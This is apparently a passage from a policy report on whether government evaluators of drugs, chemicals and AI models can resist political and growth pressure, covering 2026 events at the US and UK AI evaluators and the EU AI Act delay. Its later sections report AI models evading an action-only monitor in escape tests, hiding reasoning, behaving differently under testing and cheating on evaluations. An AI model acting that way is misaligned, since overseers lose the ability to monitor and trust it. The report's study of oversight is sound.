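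A separate growth duty has applied since 2017 to many other British regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. They must consider the desirability of economic growth, although official guidance says this does not excuse breaking the rules. The government extended the duty to the energy, water and communications regulators in 2024. There is little evidence on whether it has changed technical findings. Researchers could test this by comparing similar decisions before and after the duty took effect, using regulators that joined later as a comparison group.

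Ministers can also promote growth by changing who runs a regulator. In January 2025 the chair of Britain's competition regulator left, and the finance minister said the post needed someone who shared the government's aims for growth. Ranking a regulator's duties carefully offers limited protection if ministers can replace its leaders for giving growth too little weight.

### The safeguards compared

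Most of this evidence is correlational. Agencies often adopt safeguards after a scandal, so those with the most protection may also have had the most trouble. Effective safeguards also leave little evidence. If a manager decides not to pressure a reviewer because the reviewer's signed assessment will become public, nobody records the decision. The table lists the best evidence available for each safeguard, though some of it is weak.

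| Safeguard | Pressure it answers | Best evidence for it | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal | Threats to the jobs of commissioners or staff | Far fewer federal employees felt safe reporting violations in 2025 than in 2024, in the two surveys that Bednar compares | Courts strike it down, or enforce it too late to help |
| Dissent channel and whistleblower law | Managers who ignore or punish disagreement | Inspectors confirmed retaliation against EPA scientists, and the eteplirsen appeal put both sides on record | Deadlines discourage disputes, and remedies take years |
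| Outside advisers | Managers who overrule staff in private | The FDA followed 88 percent of votes in the study by Daval and colleagues, though agreement doesn't prove influence | The agency stops asking, or politicians choose the members |
| Published, signed reasons | Overrides that nobody has to explain | Investigators could reconstruct disputes where earlier drafts survived | Staff settle disputes orally, or the agency stops publishing |
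| Fees without speed targets | Hurry caused by tying money to deadlines | Olson found that fees cut review times by more than extra resources could explain | Reviews drag on, and companies bargain when fees need renewal |
| A safety mandate that ranks above growth | Demands to favour an industry | The Financial Services Authority's account of the Royal Bank of Scotland's failure | Ministers press for growth anyway, or replace the leaders |

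## What has been observed at government AI evaluators

The safeguards that protect drug, chemical and reactor reviewers are meant for cases where an agency has a decision to make and someone may try to overrule its staff. Most AI evaluators have no such decision to make. In the United States and Britain, government staff test advanced AI models and tell the developer and other officials what they found, but they can't legally keep a model off the market.

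### What evaluators do and what they can see

Evaluators mainly look for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological and chemical weapons. They often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score a model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one called DualChem, which Scale AI published to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Evaluators also try to "jailbreak" models, or get around the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests.

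Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. For a closed model, testers need the developer's cooperation, especially to test it before release or with its safeguards switched off. The American evaluator gets this access through voluntary agreements. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the evaluator signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

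President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. It does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The EU's AI Act formally goes further, letting the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

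### An evaluator with two jobs

The Biden administration set up the American evaluator as the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change as keeping the same core mission under a new name.

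The name changed again in the autumn of 2026. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that in late September Trump made "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI, as part of an effort to counter a public backlash. The evaluator is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its official tasks include testing models for national security risks, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Its staff also represent American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work with other NIST staff to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

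This mandate includes two tasks that can conflict. If the staff found a serious weakness in an American model while European officials were deciding how strictly to regulate such models, publishing the finding would serve the first task but hurt the second, whereas publishing a damaging finding about a Chinese model would serve both.

The two jobs don't always conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that the United States can't credibly lead on international standards without trusted ways to test AI. The former nuclear officials made a similar argument, that a strict regulator helps exports. This reasoning holds for the centre's reputation over many years, but it is little help to a manager when a bad result would embarrass an important American company next week.

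### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

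In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. The account comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. Critics feared officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but if reporting is informal and nobody writes down who gave an instruction, investigators can't reconstruct it later, though they partly could at the EPA.

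The centre has also published less. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By November, the Associated Press had reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

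The centre has continued to publish some work since the reported halt. NIST's list of its publications includes assessments of two Chinese open-weight models that Z.ai released after that point, GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 in August. It also includes joint work with the British evaluator, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027. The list includes no new assessment of a leading American model.

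There is a legitimate security reason for this pattern. A detailed report on how well an American model hacks could help attackers choose their tools, while anyone can already examine an open-weight Chinese model. Companies may also have shared closed models on condition of secrecy. But one would equally expect an evaluator with a duty to secure American dominance to publicize the weaknesses of rivals' models and not those of American ones. The text of the June instruction would help to show which reason counted. Meanwhile, outsiders can't check the centre's work on the models that most Americans use.

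### When officials chose restriction

In most of the cases from other industries, political pressure favoured faster or easier approval, but the most dramatic American decisions on AI in 2026 did the opposite.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate these users from the rest in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

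The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It had an interest in saying so, but an evaluator could easily test the claim by giving the same code to several models and comparing the results. Neither side published such a comparison at the time.

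According to Transformer, Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities and the centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but these evaluations seem to have had little influence. Transformer reported that the outcome depended on a contest between the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal officials access to future models before release and to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

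The centre had a larger part in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the new model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The centre then tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

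Transformer's description of the centre as peripheral therefore seems too strong for GPT-5.6, although nobody has published evidence that the centre's results settled the matter. The White House's answer raises a different problem, because if officials ask a company to hold back a model and then deny having made a decision, reviewers have no finding to sign and the company has nothing to appeal. OpenAI complained that it was working without concrete standards. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

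Officials cited security for these restrictions and made access harder, so this is not an example of competitiveness loosening a review. The officials may have been right about the danger. The restrictions still show why technical independence matters to companies as well as to the public, because political superiors can ignore an evaluator who finds a model safe enough just as easily as one who finds it dangerous.

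### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

The June order has a clearer link to competitiveness. It opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and makes "global AI dominance" a goal. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry pushed for 14.

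Someone evidently weighed speed against time for testing, but the order didn't loosen review in the usual sense. The 90 days never applied to anybody, and the order could fairly be called a tightening because it added a testing period to a system that had no standard one.

The order puts the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered". NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. The threshold depends on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would apparently not be covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

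The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document or its testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Keeping the exact test questions secret is sensible, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, but that doesn't explain why the procedure must also be secret. Drug companies know the FDA's review standard in advance without knowing how their trials will turn out.

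In late September, six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that when Trump was asked about guardrails, he said there was a belief in "tremendous self-regulation" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. The administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

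### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it is much bigger than the American centre, with more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

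The British institute also appears to have more influence than the American centre. Its technology chief advises the prime minister, and it works with the government's cybersecurity agency. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies published documents describing the models' safety tests. Transformer found that these documents list several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre.

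Companies write those documents, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. Anthropic said that both governments had spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, and American testers may have reported weaknesses that the company or the government kept confidential. But the British institute also publishes its own findings, which are awkward for the whole industry. In December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, it reported that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that when told to escape weak simulated test environments, these models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

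More money can't fully explain this difference, because publishing a finished report costs little. The British institute isn't explicitly tasked with securing national dominance, as the American centre is. But it sits within a science and technology ministry that promotes the AI industry, so its independence depends partly on ministers continuing to tolerate unwelcome findings. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if it advised against releasing a model from a company that Britain badly wanted to attract.

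### Europe's delay

The European Union has postponed some of the duties in its AI Act. The Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that control safety functions in machinery, to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

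The European Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a programme to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Its other, practical reason was that the technical standards for compliance weren't ready, so companies would have had to meet legal duties without knowing what counted as meeting them.

The case passes the first two parts of the test, because the competitiveness argument is on record and the dates changed. The evidence on cause is mixed, since the missing standards might have forced a delay anyway. If the standards are finished well before December 2027, a government worried only about readiness would have no reason to postpone the duties again, so another delay would suggest that competitiveness also mattered.

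A delay leaves the eventual standard intact, but companies can sell systems in the meantime without meeting the duties. Some of those systems may never have to meet them, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use before its duties begin. The amendment also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people from December 2026.

### Who should do the evaluating

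American legislators and outside groups disagree about who should test models and what should follow from the results. The table compares five proposals. Two are House bills that Transformer describes, and a third is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell. The Federation of American Scientists proposed the research centres. The fifth is Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October, as The Next Web recounted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

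| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Private auditors, licensed by a centre moved out of NIST | Developers must have an auditor but needn't follow its advice |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | The existing centre, with up to $20 million, while a study considers moving it | No new power |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (Senate) | The existing centre, made permanent inside NIST | No new enforcement power |
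| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The government could block a model by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Federally funded research centres | Nonprofit laboratories that already work for the Defense Department | Government agencies would still make the final designation |

Licensing private auditors would bring in expertise that the government can't easily hire. The Federation of American Scientists notes that people with new doctorates who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government pay, and senior researchers five times as much. But if a developer chooses and pays its auditor, auditors will compete for its business, and a strict one may lose it. There is a similar risk when aircraft makers employ the people who approve their designs. A licence helps only if the centre is willing to revoke it when an auditor is lax, and Anthropic's draft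 would leave out that check.

The same draft would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only with evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Release would therefore be the default in almost every case. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. But the draft's court hearing would force officials to produce their evidence, which they didn't do when they shut down Fable. A lower threshold with the same hearing would keep that advantage and stop more of the dangerous models.

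The Senate bill would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. Its list of tasks for the centre includes finding ways to promote AI development but not fighting foreign regulation or securing dominance, which would weaken the dual mandate. But the centre could use only public information or what companies chose to share. It could not pass on anything a company labelled confidential, even to an agency that needed it, except as combined results that didn't identify their source. A developer could therefore probably keep a bad result secret by marking the underlying data confidential.

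Moving the centre wouldn't necessarily free it from a dual mandate. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or Defense, because Commerce exists to promote growth. The Energy Department has the computers and the security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes keeping a much larger centre inside Commerce. Under the group's separate plan for a national AI laboratory, Commerce would sponsor the laboratory, which would hire outside the civil service and support exports as well as test models. Giving promotion and technical review to different bodies, as Congress did when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, would separate them more reliably than moving the centre to another department.

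### What METR could see

Evaluators independent of government also have the access problem. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

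METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. That reason will stop holding as models improve, and METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have reached a more favourable view than METR did. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing critics unflattering material and letting them publish their conclusion. Another company might not do the same, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can't know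 what else it hasn't been shown.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about access probably transfers best. The FAA's specialists couldn't object to flight software that Boeing hadn't fully described to them, and AI evaluators are in the same position with any closed model. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose certain systems. A similar duty for AI developers could cover known safety failures and internal test results, and would help evaluators even if they couldn't block a release.

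AI evaluators could also easily adopt the practice of written findings. An evaluator can date and sign an estimate of a model's risk before anyone at the White House gives an opinion. Where the details would help attackers, it could publish a summary immediately and the rest later. If the centre had done this for Fable, people could now compare its assessment with what officials did.

The research on drug deadlines is harder to apply to AI evaluators. FDA reviewers must decide whether to approve a drug, and they seem to make more errors when they decide near a deadline. Trump's order limits evaluators' exclusive access to a model to 30 days, but it doesn't require an approval decision at the end. Too little time would leave tests unfinished but wouldn't necessarily lead to a mistaken approval. If Congress required evaluators to decide whether to approve models, the drug research would become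 much more relevant.

Protection from dismissal may be the weakest of the possible safeguards. Burns's four days as director show how insecure the post is, but since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, even commissioners with fixed terms can rarely count on keeping their jobs. Establishing the centre by statute would do more to protect the centre itself than its director.

The pressures are similar across these fields. American officials describe AI as a race with China, and the developers are also racing each other, so any delay has a visible downside. The evidence is very different, because a drug reviewer asks whether a treatment beats a placebo by a stated margin, while AI evaluators have no settled pass mark. If they found that a model gave a novice 20 percent more success at some step in making a weapon, they would have no law or guidance for deciding whether that is too much.

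Government AI evaluators also have no long record of outcomes to learn from. Researchers needed years of data on hundreds of drugs to detect the effect of deadlines, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Even a record with no disasters would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If each of 40 models had an independent one in 100 chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a two in three chance that none did (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67).

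Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The American centre's research blog has covered cheating on AI agent evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to investigate how a model got its score, which takes more time and deeper access than recording the score.

### The case against fixing standards too early

Critics of regulation argue, with good reason, that a bad standard can be worse than none. The old interference limits on low-orbit satellites stayed in force long after they were out of date, and AI changes faster than satellites. A benchmark may separate dangerous models from safe ones this year, but every model may pass it next year. Developers can also train for any test whose contents they know.

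The Fable shutdown shows the harm an unrealistic standard could do. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreaks, and that blocking models on that ground would essentially halt all new releases. If that is right, a law that demanded perfect resistance would stop companies from replacing weaker models with safer ones, including those that defenders use to find and fix flaws. Strict fixed rules might also favor the largest developers, which can afford to comply, much as Stigler expected regulation to favor established firms.

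But the lack of a standard also did harm in the same case. Anthropic couldn't have met a requirement that nobody had written down, and its customers lost the models overnight. Legislators could avoid much of both problems by fixing the procedure in law and leaving the threshold open to revision. The law would require access for evaluators, a signed finding and a public reason from whoever decides. The evaluator would set a threshold for each kind of danger, and each threshold would lapse on a set date unless someone showed that it still made sense. Japan's expiring approvals similarly put the burden of proof on companies, but here it would fall on the regulator, which would need enough staff to redo the work each time. The American centre doesn't have enough staff for that on $10 million a year.
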